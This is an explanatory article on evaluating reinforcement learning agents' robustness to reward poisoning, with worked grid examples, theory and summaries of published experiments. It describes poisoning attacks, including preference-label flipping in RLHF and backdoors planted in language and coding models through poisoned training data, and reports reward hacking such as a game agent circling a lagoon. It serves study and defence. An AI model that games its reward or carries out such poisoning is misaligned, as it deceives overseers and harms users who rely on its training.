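# Measuring the robustness of reinforcement learning agents to reward poisoning

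## What reward poisoning is and what an evaluator measures

Reward poisoning is an attack on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The attacker alters the reward during training so that the agent learns behaviour its designers did not want. The attack can succeed even when the learning algorithm and the rest of the training work as intended.

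The damage from reward poisoning is awkward to measure because evaluators usually judge an agent by its reward. If that reward has been tampered with, the agent will tend to look well trained.

### States, actions and rewards

A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, might be cleaning a flat with ten patches of dirt. At each step the robot is in some state (where it stands, which patches remain, how much charge it has) and chooses an action, such as moving forward or turning left. It then enters a new state and receives a reward of 1 for each patch it picks up, or 0 if it picks up none. An episode is one run of the task, which here ends once the floor is clean or 200 steps have passed.

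The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Learning is then a search for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The value function V(s) gives the return that a policy can expect from state s onwards. Without discounting, a competent robot that starts in the dirty flat has a value of 10, and with four patches left it has a value of 4. Such estimates let an agent judge a move that earns nothing now by where the move leads.

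Poisoning splits the reward in two. The true reward r_t is the one the designers intended. The observed reward is what the agent receives in training:

$$\hat r_t = r_t + \delta_t,$$

where δ_t is the attacker's change, and is zero at every step the attacker leaves alone. Suppose the attacker adds 1 whenever the robot stands on the hall mat, which is already clean. A robot that stays on the mat until the time limit collects an observed return close to 200, while one that cleans the whole flat and avoids the mat collects 10. A learner that maximises observed reward will prefer the mat. Its true return, the plain sum of true rewards over the episode, is 0.

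An evaluator can measure several things about this robot, and averaging them would describe it badly. The task success rate, the share of episodes that end with a clean floor, is zero. Episodes last 200 steps, which on its own would also be consistent with a slow, thorough cleaner. If the only stated rule is to keep out of the nursery, rule compliance is perfect. The attack success rate, the share of attacked situations in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, is 100%.

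### What the attacker can touch, and what they want

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what they can alter and by how much, and what they want to achieve. In the most studied setting, the attacker alters rewards as they arrive. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) places the attacker between the environment and the agent. At every step, the attacker sees the state, the action and the true reward, then sends the agent a reward of their own choosing. The paper's practical example is training in an untrusted simulator, where someone else controls the reward output. In offline learning, the agent trains on a stored log of past behaviour, which the attacker can edit once, before training begins.

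Language models often learn from human comparisons instead of numerical rewards. A person sees two responses and marks the better one. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker who can flip these labels in an existing dataset but cannot add invented comparisons. For the simple class of policies they analyse, each flip shifts the training gradient (the direction in which the model's parameters move) by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The attacker must therefore find a set of flips whose shifts add up to the one they need. Sometimes no such set exists, and the attacker cannot produce the behaviour they want however many labels they flip.

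Many reasoning models now train on verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one common algorithm of this type, group relative policy optimisation, as essentially robust to preference poisoning by construction, since it uses no outside preference labels. This is correct, but the algorithm can be attacked in other ways. The same paper cites an attack in a decentralised setting, where untrusted machines generate the responses. The observed reward can also differ from the intended one when the checking program is intact. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) left the program unchanged but added a small amount of poisoned data to the training set, so that harmful responses earned large positive rewards and refusals earned negative ones.

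The attack budget limits how often and how strongly the attacker may change rewards. Papers express this budget in different units, which do not convert into one another. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues add up the absolute size of every change, and Yang and colleagues count flipped labels. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) fixes the fraction of time steps at which the agent sees a corrupted reward.

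Studies of reward poisoning tend to assume a well-informed attacker. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a study of a wireless-network controller, the attacker knows both the environment and the learning algorithm. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove their main results for an equally well-informed attacker, then test a weaker one who must first estimate the environment. Their evidence for the weaker attacker is mainly experimental. Assuming a well-informed attacker is reasonable in a robustness test, because withstanding an ignorant one is only weak evidence of robustness. However, the damage measured in such studies may exceed what an outsider could cause.

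Attackers also differ in their goals. The attacker in the wireless study wants to do general damage. They wait until the agent's recent rewards indicate good performance, then reverse the sign of the reward or shrink it, so that useful actions look harmful. A targeted attacker wants the agent to adopt a particular policy. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues count such an attack as successful only if, under the altered rewards, the target policy is the best choice at every stage and in every state the learner can reach. An agent under attack might lose most of its true return without ever adopting the target policy, so a low attack success rate does not show that the attack did little harm.

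### Altered observations, noise and reward hacking

Wu and colleagues list the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies as five things an attacker could target. A sticker that confuses a trained robot's camera is an attack on observations at test time. It leaves the policy unchanged, so the robot behaves well again once the sticker is removed. Reward poisoning changes the policy, so the damage remains after the attacker loses access.

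Reward poisoning can also happen after training if the agent is still learning from the rewards the attacker changes. An in-context reinforcement learning agent, for example, adapts to a new task using the recent rewards in its input, with no change to its parameters. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* therefore places its attack at test time, when this kind of agent learns.

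Random noise is an easier problem than reward poisoning. Errors that are as likely to raise a reward as to lower it tend to cancel over many samples. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) points out that errors in corrupted rewards need not cancel, because the observed reward may be wrong in the same direction every time. Mixed results from language models fit this distinction. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reviews one line of work in which training tolerates up to 20% noise in the checking program, and another in which systematic errors delay learning, stall it or make it collapse. In the paper's own experiments, two repairs that removed equally many of the checking program's errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. Where errors occur can therefore matter more than how many there are. Because an attacker can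 choose where they occur, training with random noise is a poor substitute for training under attack.

Reward hacking happens without an attacker, when the agent finds and exploits a flaw in the reward. Everitt and colleagues cite an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) formalises the problem for language models. The checker assigns a reward of R(x, y) = 1 when it accepts response y to prompt x, while c(x, y) records whether the response is correct. The analysis assumes that the checker accepts every correct response, so R and c differ only on wrong answers that pass. Training maximises the probability of acceptance, so a wrong answer that passes receives the same reward as a correct one.

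The boat in the lagoon and the vacuum on the mat behave in much the same way, although a designer's oversight explains the boat's behavior and an attacker explains the vacuum's. An evaluator cannot tell which cause was responsible by looking at the finished policy. To attribute a loss in performance to an attack, the evaluator has to train the same agent without the attacker and compare the two results.

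### Why the evaluator needs a reward the attacker did not touch

Everitt and colleagues gave an early formal statement of the problem. They take the standard mathematical description of a task, the Markov decision process, and add a corruption function that turns the true reward of each state into an observed one. The function covers software bugs, faulty sensors and hijacked channels. Because it is fixed for each state, it is a weaker threat than a poisoner who changes tactics during training. They judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the environment from the start.

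Their first result is that, without some assumption about the corruption, no policy can bring its worst-case regret below half of the largest worst-case regret possible. The proof pairs any environment whose true reward in state s is R(s), on a scale from 0 to 1, with a second whose true reward is 1 − R(s), and adjusts the corruption so that the observed rewards are identical. The agent has the same experiences in both environments, so it acts the same way in both. Over t steps its two true returns must add up to t, so whatever it gains in one environment it loses in the other.

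An evaluator who has only the log of observed rewards is in the agent's position. The log fits both worlds.

Everitt and colleagues show that limiting the corruption is not enough to protect an agent, even when some states are known to be safe and at most q of the others are corrupt. This holds even in an easy environment where the agent can reach every state, stay in any state, and find decent rewards in many places. With n risky states, the average regret per step can reach 1 − 1/n. For 100 risky states that is 0.99 out of a possible 1, and the construction in the proof corrupts only two of them. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward does no better than one that maximizes the observed reward directly. This is because an ordinary agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets an observation that contradicts a corrupt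 reward.

The problem becomes solvable when the agent can also observe a state's reward from other states. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, at most one of them corrupt, whose observed rewards are 0 and 1. An ordinary agent cannot tell whether the true rewards are (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1). If the agent can observe both rewards from each state, and gets (0, 1) both times, those must be the true rewards, because otherwise both states would be corrupt. In general, if at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn the true reward when it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, which guarantees that a majority vote is correct. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes each state's reward only from that state, so the vote works only when q is zero.

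They also offer a partial solution that needs no extra information. The agent picks at random among the states with high observed reward instead of seeking the state with the highest. In the same easy environments, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06. This guarantee depends on good states being far more common than corrupt ones.

An evaluator builds the safe state deliberately. It may be the designers' original reward code, stored where the attacker cannot reach it, or a separate measurement, such as the weight of dust in the vacuum's bin. This takes little extra work in experiments, because the experimenter plays the attacker and still has the true reward. It is harder in deployed systems, where, for instance, a held-out portion of a poisoned preference dataset contains the same poison as the rest and cannot serve as the check.

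### Laboratory demonstrations and real incidents

The attacks described so far come from theory and laboratory experiments, but the weaknesses they rely on are ordinary. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues mention recommender systems, which adapt to user behaviour that someone could manipulate. Yang and colleagues consider label flipping plausible in practice because many training pipelines use preference data collected in advance.

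"Poisoning" can mean several things in recent security press reports, so they need careful reading. On 12 November 2026 Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report on coding agents, described research on poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model), not poisoned rewards. The mechanism is clearer in Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a laboratory study that is probably the research behind the Microsoft report, since the two share three authors and a subject. Syros and colleagues planted a backdoor, meaning misbehaviour that appears only under a trigger, by fine-tuning models on example transcripts, some of which paired the trigger with a malicious command. They then used reinforcement learning, with a program scoring coding tasks, to repair the ability that the fine-tuning had damaged. On the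 smaller of their two models, the attack succeeded in 94.8% of trials before this stage and in 96.2% after twelve steps of it.

So the poison was in the examples, and the backdoor was in place before any reward was used. The overview of the method does include optional reward shaping to tune the strength of the backdoor, so an attacker with full control of training could use rewards as well. Citing the Microsoft report as a case of reward poisoning would still be a mistake.

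A documented incident from the same month is less closely related to reward poisoning. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reported that two malicious releases of a Microsoft software package for building agents stole login credentials for cloud and development services. The attack altered software, not training rewards. An intruder with that kind of access might also be able to rewrite a reward function, but that is an inference. For now, the case for testing is based on demonstrated weakness and plausible access, which is weaker evidence than a record of past attacks would be.

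### Robustness as a relation

It follows that "this agent is robust to reward poisoning" is an unfinished sentence. Robustness relates an attack and its budget to a change in behaviour. Let π₀ be the policy an agent learns without interference, and π_{A,B} the policy it learns under attack A with budget B. For a measure m, such as true return or rule compliance, the change is

$$\Delta_m(A, B) = m(\pi_0) - m(\pi_{A,B}).$$

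An agent is robust to a given attack, at a given budget and on a given measure, if the change in that measure stays within a tolerance set in advance. For the attack success rate the sign is reversed, because an increase is the worse result. A small change under a weak attack is little evidence that the agent would withstand a stronger one.

Robustness also depends on the environment. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that some tasks are intrinsically robust to a targeted attacker. In these tasks, forcing the target policy takes a budget that grows in proportion to the number of training episodes, even when the learner is a standard algorithm with no defence. In other tasks, an attacker can force the target policy on the same learner with a budget that becomes negligible per episode as training goes on. A good result may therefore reflect the test task more than the agent. The choice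 of measure can be just as misleading. Under the same attack at the same budget, the vacuum on the mat lost all ten points of its true return but nothing on rule compliance.

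## How corrupted rewards change what an agent does

An agent estimates the value of an action partly from the states that follow it, so a false reward in one state also changes the agent's estimates for earlier states, including those whose rewards the attacker did not change.

A common learning rule shows how this happens. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives the observed reward r̂, it revises its estimate of the value of s:

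$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[\hat r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right].$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the outcome (the reward plus the agent's estimate for the next state) and what the agent expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference is added to the old estimate.

In a simple example, an agent moves on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds 10. Without discounting, the cell beside the goal is worth 9 and the cell before it is worth 8. After the agent has learned these values, an attacker changes the goal reward to −10. The agent's next step into the goal gives a total reward of −11. With a learning rate of α = 0.5, its estimate for the cell beside the goal drops from 9 to −1. On the next run, the agent receives the correct reward of −1 for stepping from the earlier cell to the cell beside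 the goal. Its estimate for the earlier cell still drops from 8 to 3, because the estimate for the cell beside the goal is now wrong.

Under this rule the error travels back one cell per run. After enough runs it reaches the start, where it can change the agent's first move.

### Three attacks on one grid

Adding a few details to the same grid shows how different changes to the reward lead to different behaviour. Reaching the goal ends the episode, entering a forbidden cell carries a penalty of 8, and the time limit is 12 steps. A legal route reaches the goal in 8 steps, for a return of 10 − 8 = 2. A shortcut through the forbidden cell takes 4 steps, for a return of 10 − 4 − 8 = −2. An agent that waits out the time limit, away from both the goal and the forbidden cell, gets a return of −12. A competent agent trained on the true reward takes the legal route.

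Attack A adds 5 to the reward at the forbidden cell. Attack B flips the goal reward from 10 to −10. Attack C subtracts a further 2 from the reward at every step. The observed return of each behaviour under each attack is shown below, with the best under each attack in bold.

| Behaviour | No attack | A: bonus at forbidden cell | B: goal reward flipped | C: extra cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
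| Legal route | **2** | 2 | −18 | −14 |
| Shortcut | −2 | **3** | −22 | **−10** |
| Waiting | −12 | −12 | **−12** | −36 |

Under attack A the forbidden cell still carries a penalty of 3, so the agent gains nothing by staying there. The shortcut now has a higher return than the legal route, as it would with any bonus above 4. Under attack B both routes end with a penalty of 10, so the agent does better by never completing either one. Attack C lowers the return of every behaviour, but it applies the extra penalty eight times on the legal route and only four times on the shortcut.

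If the agent learns the best behaviour under each altered reward, an evaluator who runs it afterwards will record these results.

| Attack | Learned behaviour | Task success | Episode length | Violations per episode | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Legal route | 100% | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A | Shortcut | 100% | 4 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| B | Waiting | 0% | 12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |
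| C | Shortcut | 100% | 4 | 1 | −2 | −10 |

The observed return is misleading in a different way under each attack. Under A, it is 3, higher than the unattacked agent's 2, so the attack looks like a small improvement in training. Under B, it equals the true return because the agent never reaches the goal and so never receives the altered reward. Comparing the finished agent's observed and true rewards would therefore not reveal the attack. Under C, the observed return makes the agent look worse than it is.

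Attacks A and C produce the same policy, so only the training rewards could tell them apart.

The task success rate does not detect attacks A and C, and a count of violations does not detect B. Episode length changes under all three attacks, but it halves under A and C, which usually counts as an improvement in navigation. True return falls under all three, but a true return of −2 does not show that the agent broke a rule. Averaging the columns into one number would hide even more.

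### The same change at every step

Attack C might look harmless, since it treats every state alike. It changes the agent's choice because the routes differ in length. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version. Their attacker changes the reward by a fixed amount δ at randomly chosen steps, picking each step with probability κ. If a policy π has true value V^π and its episodes last L^π steps on average, its value under the altered reward is

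$$\hat V^{\pi} = V^{\pi} + \kappa\,\delta\,L^{\pi}.$$

(They write the last term with a minus sign, so a positive change is a penalty.) For attack C, κ is 1 and δ is −2, which gives 2 − 16 = −14 for the legal route and −2 − 8 = −10 for the shortcut. An attacker who subtracted 4 from the reward at half the steps, chosen at random, would produce the same expected values.

An attacker can push an agent towards shorter episodes by penalising every step, or towards longer ones by adding a bonus to every step. If the attacker on the grid adds 2 to every step instead of subtracting 2, each step earns the agent a net 1. The agent then maximises its observed return by taking a legal detour that reaches the goal on the twelfth step, which earns 22, compared with 18 for the direct legal route. The detour's true return is 10 − 12 = −2, the same as the shortcut's, even though the detour is legal.

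Some uniform attacks do nothing at all. Xu and colleagues call an attack trivial if the agent still does as well as its learning algorithm would guarantee without an attacker. Their Lemma 5.2 gives two conditions under which a uniform attack is trivial:

- Every policy has the same expected episode length. The attack then adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so their order stays the same.
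- Better policies always have longer episodes and the attacker adds reward, or better policies always have shorter episodes and the attacker takes reward away. The attack then widens the gaps that already separate good policies from bad ones.

MountainCar, a standard test task, is an example of the second condition. An underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it receives a reward of −1 per step until it gets out or 200 steps have passed. A policy's value is therefore minus its episode length. An extra penalty per step only gives the agent more reason to hurry, but if the attacker adds more than 1 per step on average, the agent does best by staying in the valley. In CartPole, where the agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, the effects are reversed. A bonus is harmless, and a large enough penalty teaches the agent to drop the pole at once. The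 small grid meets neither condition, since the shortcut is shorter than the legal route but has a lower value.

If a MountainCar agent shows no damage when tested with a heavy penalty per step, the evaluator has learned nothing about its robustness, because any competent learner would pass the test.

The lemma covers only which policy is best. It relies on the assumption that the algorithm will find a nearly optimal policy for whatever fixed rewards it receives, and experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that this can fail. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, every episode lasts the full 1,000 steps, so a uniform attack should not change which policy is best. Yet when they applied one to 1% of training steps, the best score reached by DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control, fell from 9,341 to 6,622, and that of TD3, a related algorithm, fell from 9,610 to 7,694. Each altered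 reward was off by 42, in a task where the average reward per step ranges from 0 to about 12. Most likely, these rare but very large errors disrupted learning without changing the best policy.

### When the best policy survives but learning fails

This failure is easier to follow in a simpler experiment from *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2021). The agents trained on 50 randomly generated 20-by-20 grids with obstacles. The goals were 20 to 25 steps from the start and gave rewards of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. All other steps gave no reward, and an episode lasted at most 500 steps. One move in ten went in a direction the agent had not chosen.

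The agents learned with SARSA, an algorithm that keeps a table of values Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. It applies much the same update as the one above, using the value of the action the agent takes next. The learning rate was 0.125 and the discount factor 0.95. The attacker knew nothing about the learner, but watched the reward channel and reversed the sign of each goal reward with probability p. In the main experiments, the attack started at episode 1,000, when the agents had already learned a route to a goal.

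Majadas and colleagues varied how the agents explored. An ε-greedy agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. A softmax agent can take any action but is more likely to take those with higher estimated values.

At p = 0.3, performance collapsed within a few episodes at every exploration setting. The ε-greedy agents with a low exploration rate later partly recovered, but those that never explored and the softmax agents did not. When p rose above 0.4, every learned policy failed. Agents that moved almost at random still reached a goal occasionally but did not relearn a route.

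On average, these attacks should not have changed what the agents learned. A goal that truly pays r has an expected observed reward of

$$(1-p)\,r + p\,(-r) = (1-2p)\,r.$$

At p = 0.3 this is 0.4r. All other rewards are zero, so the attack multiplies every policy's expected return by the same number. As long as p is below 0.5 that number is positive, and the best policy remains the best. (The threshold depends on the other rewards. On the small grid with step costs, reaching the goal by the legal route stays better than waiting until p reaches 0.7.)

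The agent receives r or −r each time, rather than the average, and with a fixed learning rate its estimates follow the most recent rewards. At p = 0.3, the long-run average reward for the last move into a goal worth 1 is 0.4. If the agent's estimate for that move starts at 0.4, each flipped reward moves it an eighth of the way towards −1, so three flips in a row take it to 0.23, then 0.07, then −0.06. An agent that kept visiting the goal would meet a run of three flips after about fifty visits on average.

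Once the estimate is negative, the agent rates moving into the goal below wandering, which earns no reward. An agent that mostly follows its estimates then avoids the goal, and so stops receiving the rewards that would correct its mistake. Majadas and colleagues offer a similar explanation: repeated negative rewards lower the values of the best actions until the agent chooses others that take it away from the goal. This is also why they found that the attacker needed the fewest flips when flipping in every episode, which left the agent no true rewards to correct its estimates.

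The problem is worse when the reward is far away. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1 at the end of a path of 20 to 25 steps is worth between 0.29 and 0.38 at the start. Flipping at p = 0.3 cuts that to between 0.12 and 0.15. The advantage of a good first move over a bad one shrinks in the same proportion, while individual rewards swing as widely as before.

Exploration can bring the agent back to a goal it has begun to avoid, but too much exploration makes it miss goals. Majadas and colleagues attribute the partial recovery at low exploration rates to frequent goal visits, which let positive rewards outnumber negative ones. They also tested agents that began with fully random movement and reduced it to none over 5,000 episodes. Even when the attack ran from the first episode, these agents did almost as well as unattacked ones if p was below 0.3. At 0.3 and 0.4, their policies got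 worse once exploration had fallen, and at 0.5 and above, the agents failed throughout. How much flipping SARSA can withstand therefore depends on how the agent explores, and results from one exploration schedule may not apply to another.

### The same threshold in language-model training

The factor 1 − 2p reappears in language-model training with pass/fail rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which the program that checks answers makes random mistakes. In the paper, J is the probability that the program passes a correct answer minus the probability that it passes a wrong one. If the program fails correct answers and passes wrong ones with the same probability p, then J = 1 − 2p.

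Group relative policy optimisation samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a model of this method, correct answers become more common when J is positive and less common when it is negative. The size of J mainly affects how fast this happens.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on about 10,000 Python problems and added random errors to the checker's verdicts. Accuracy on separate problems started at about 13%. It rose by 8.0 percentage points with a perfect checker, by 5.8 at J = 0.7 and by only 0.6 at J = 0. At J = −0.1, accuracy fell almost to zero. The gain also depended on the type of error. At J = 0.3, it was 3.2 points when the checker's only errors were rejecting correct answers, and 1.8 when its only errors were accepting wrong ones.

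The SARSA agents fared much worse than the language model. Flipping at p = 0.3 corresponds to J = 0.4, which was enough to ruin most of their policies, while the language model still improved at J = 0.3. This may be because the language model kept producing some correct answers after a run of wrong verdicts and each update drew on many prompts, whereas a SARSA agent can stop visiting the goal after a few flips. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* also requires the model to produce correct answers at least occasionally. Rad and colleagues stopped training after 1,410 updates, so their experiments do not show that a model trained with a noisy checker would eventually catch up with one trained on true verdicts.

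J is also an average, and errors can cluster. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines test suites that accidentally accept some wrong code but still have a J above zero. As the theory predicts, training did not make wrong answers more common in any of three model families. But in a run whose overall results stayed within the preset margin, close to half of the reward that leaked through weak tests went to real bugs. These bugs were concentrated on tasks that a static check could have identified beforehand.

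### Steering an agent by altering few rewards

Uniform shifts and random flips use much of the attacker's budget on rewards that make little difference. Xu and colleagues designed two more selective attacks. Their attacker knows the possible states and actions, but not how the environment responds or which algorithm the agent uses, and keeps no record of past training steps.

Both attacks follow two principles. The best policy under the altered reward should do badly at the true task, and the attacker should leave the rewards for that policy's own actions unchanged. The attacker then changes rewards only when the agent departs from that policy, which becomes rare as the agent learns it. Flipping the goal reward on the small grid has the same advantage, since an agent that has learned to wait never triggers another change. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use a similar condition to test whether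 a task can be attacked with little change to its rewards. They ask whether some set of rewards could make the target policy the best by a clear margin without changing the rewards along that policy's own path.

In the action-evasion attack, the attacker picks an arbitrary policy at the outset and subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the agent's action is close to the one that policy would choose. The agent learns to avoid one arbitrary action, or a range of similar actions, in every state. Xu and colleagues give the example of a maze. If it has many junctions with only one correct turn, the agent will probably learn to avoid the correct turn at one of them and never get out. In an open room, the agent can take other directions and loses only a few steps.

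The action-inducing attack is meant for cases like the open room. The attacker subtracts reward whenever the agent departs from an arbitrary policy, so the agent learns to copy that policy. An agent following a randomly chosen policy will usually wander without finding the exit.

If the penalty is large enough, the number of rewards the attacker must alter depends mainly on how often the agent departs from its best policy. Suppose the algorithm fails to learn with probability q, and otherwise departs from the best policy on a fraction d of its training steps. Xu and colleagues show that, for tasks with discrete actions, the expected share of altered steps is at most (1 − q)d + q. With d at 2% and q at 1%, the bound is about 3%. The attacker can therefore alter fewer rewards when the agent settles quickly on whatever the rewards favour.

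#### The experiments

Deep Q-learning uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. Xu and colleagues tested two versions of it on CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) and LunarLander (landing a small spacecraft). They also tested four standard algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) on four simulated bodies with continuous movements, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer. Training lasted 80,000 to 600,000 steps.

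The main comparisons allowed the attacker to corrupt between 0.5% and 20% of those steps. Each change was three to seven times the range of average reward per step in the task. The comparisons also limited the total change within an episode. The paper describes this limit as smaller than the gap between the best and worst true returns, but the values it lists for MountainCar and Acrobot exceed that gap. Once the attacker had used up the overall allowance, the agent received true rewards for the rest of training.

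For Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forwards without falling, the outcome can depend sharply on the budget. Without an attack, TD3 scored 3,502 and SAC scored 3,496.

| Algorithm and attack | 0.1% of steps | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, uniform | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |
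| SAC, uniform | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |

Action evasion had little effect on SAC at a budget of 0.5% but ruined its performance at 2%. Testing only the lower budget would have made SAC look robust. The action-inducing attack, however, did less damage at 2% than at 1% against both algorithms. Part of that difference may be chance, because each setting had only ten runs and the results of some runs differed widely.

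Across the other tasks, the uniform attack was usually the weakest of the three, but neither selective attack was consistently the strongest. Action evasion did far more damage to DDPG on HalfCheetah, while the action-inducing attack did more damage to one of the Q-learning agents on MountainCar. Both attacks failed in some cases, including against one of the Q-learning algorithms on LunarLander. Xu and colleagues suggest that this algorithm may not have learned efficiently enough there for their assumption to hold. If so, the agent withstood the attack because it learned poorly, which is not a desirable form of robustness.

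Attackers who knew more could usually do more harm. In most settings, action evasion was stronger when the attacker steered the agent away from an expert policy's actions rather than a random policy's. To do this, the attacker needs a good policy before training begins, so the main results probably understate what a well-informed attacker could do.

Reversing the sign of every reward makes the worst policy look best, but it uses up the attack budget very quickly because the attacker has to keep altering rewards even when the agent behaves as they want. Allowed to alter rewards on only 1% of steps in Hopper, Xu and colleagues reduced TD3's score to 3,157 by flipping, compared with 159 by action evasion. Flipping worked much better on the grids of Majadas and colleagues, where the goal reward was the only one to flip. Even without a budget limit, flipping is not always the most harmful change.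 In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, shrinking the wireless controller's rewards suppressed learning more than reversing them at one setting of the attack.

#### Scoring the best policy instead of the last

For all the Hopper scores above, Xu and colleagues tested the agent's true performance after each epoch (a fixed block of training), kept the highest result from each run and averaged these over ten runs. This is a demanding standard for the attacker, who has to keep the agent from ever performing well, so a low score is strong evidence of damage.

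A high score is harder to interpret because the agent may have learned a good policy early and lost it later. Someone who deployed the final policy would then get a much worse result. Picking out the best policy also requires a reward that the attacker has not altered.

Xu and colleagues separately compared action evasion with an earlier attack, VA2C-P, using the average reward per episode over the whole of training. On Swimmer with PPO, this was 30.1 without an attack, 25.5 under VA2C-P and 14.8 under action evasion. This average includes the slow early stages of learning, so it measures the attack's effect during training more than the quality of the final policy.

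Whether an attack shows up in the results can depend on how the agents are scored. Majadas and colleagues began flipping rewards at episode 1,000, when their agents already knew a route to a goal. If those agents were scored by the best policy seen in training, they would show almost no damage, even at the flip rates that destroyed every policy they had learned.

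## Return lost for a given attack budget

The most direct measure of damage is the fall in true return, V(π₀) − V(π_A), where V(π) is the average true return per episode of a policy π, π₀ is the policy the agent learns without interference, and π_A is the policy it learns under attack A.

On the small grid, attack A (the bonus at the forbidden cell) lowers the agent's return by 4, and attack B (the flipped goal reward) lowers it by 14.

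Observed return cannot replace V here. The gap between observed and true return measures only how much the attacker is still changing the rewards. That gap is 5 per episode under attack A and 0 under attack B, although B does more than three times as much damage.

Losses in raw points can't be compared across tasks. Dividing each loss by the difference between the clean agent's return and a poor baseline's return works better than dividing by the clean return alone, which gives misleading percentages when that return is near zero or negative. On the grid, for example, attack A's loss would be 200% of the clean return if that return were 2. With waiting as the baseline, attack A's loss is 29% of the difference and attack B's is 100%. The evaluator has to name the baseline, because a worse one makes every loss look smaller.

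### Three ways to count a budget

An attacker's budget can limit the number of altered steps, the largest change at any one step, or the total of all changes. Xu and colleagues build the first two into a definition. They call an attack (V, B, C)-efficient if

$$\mathbb{E}[V(\pi)] = V, \qquad \max_t |\delta_t| = B, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathbf{1}[\delta_t \neq 0]\Big] = C,$$

where π is the best policy the agent finds during training and δ_t is the attacker's change at step t. In words, the attacker alters C steps on average, by at most B each, and leaves the agent with a true return of V. Of two attacks with the same B and C, the one with the lower V is stronger. The definition omits the total change.

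Which of two attacks is larger can depend on which of the three counts is used. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi et al., 2025) presents a benchmark of more than sixty tasks in which an experimenter can disturb an agent's observations, rewards, actions or surroundings. In one test, PPO was trained on HalfCheetah with random noise added to its rewards, with a standard deviation of 0.1 at the lowest setting. A hypothetical attacker might instead change only 1% of the rewards in the same task, but by 40 each. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the two compare roughly as follows:

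| Disturbance | Altered steps | Average size of a change | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (Gu and colleagues) | 1,000 | 0.08 | 80 |
| Imagined attack on 1% of steps | 10 | 40 | 400 |

The noise changes a hundred times as many steps, but each change is about five hundred times smaller, so the total change is about five times smaller.

Gu and colleagues usually score an agent by its performance in the original, undisturbed environment, which is the right way to measure lost return. But their reward tests are weak evidence about poisoning, because the results they report come from random noise, even though the benchmark also allows adversarial changes to rewards. The noise averages zero, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. They conclude that training with disturbances may even improve an agent's later return in clean conditions, though noise did lower returns when two agents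 controlled the runner jointly.

### Damage as a curve

A single figure for "return under attack" gives little information because the damage depends on the budget. Plotting the remaining true return against C, with B held fixed, is more informative.

Suppose agents X and Y each earn 100 points without an attack. Both earn 98 when the attacker alters 0.1% of steps. At 1%, X earns 5 and Y earns 65, and at 2% both earn 1. An evaluator who tested only at 1% would call Y far more robust, while one who tested only at 0.1% or 2% would see no difference.

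An agent's worst-case return can never rise as the attack budget grows, because an attacker can leave part of the budget unused. Measured return can still rise, by chance or because an attack uses a larger budget poorly. Even the lowest measured return reflects only the attacks that were tried. A better attack could lower it further, so these experiments give an upper bound on robustness.

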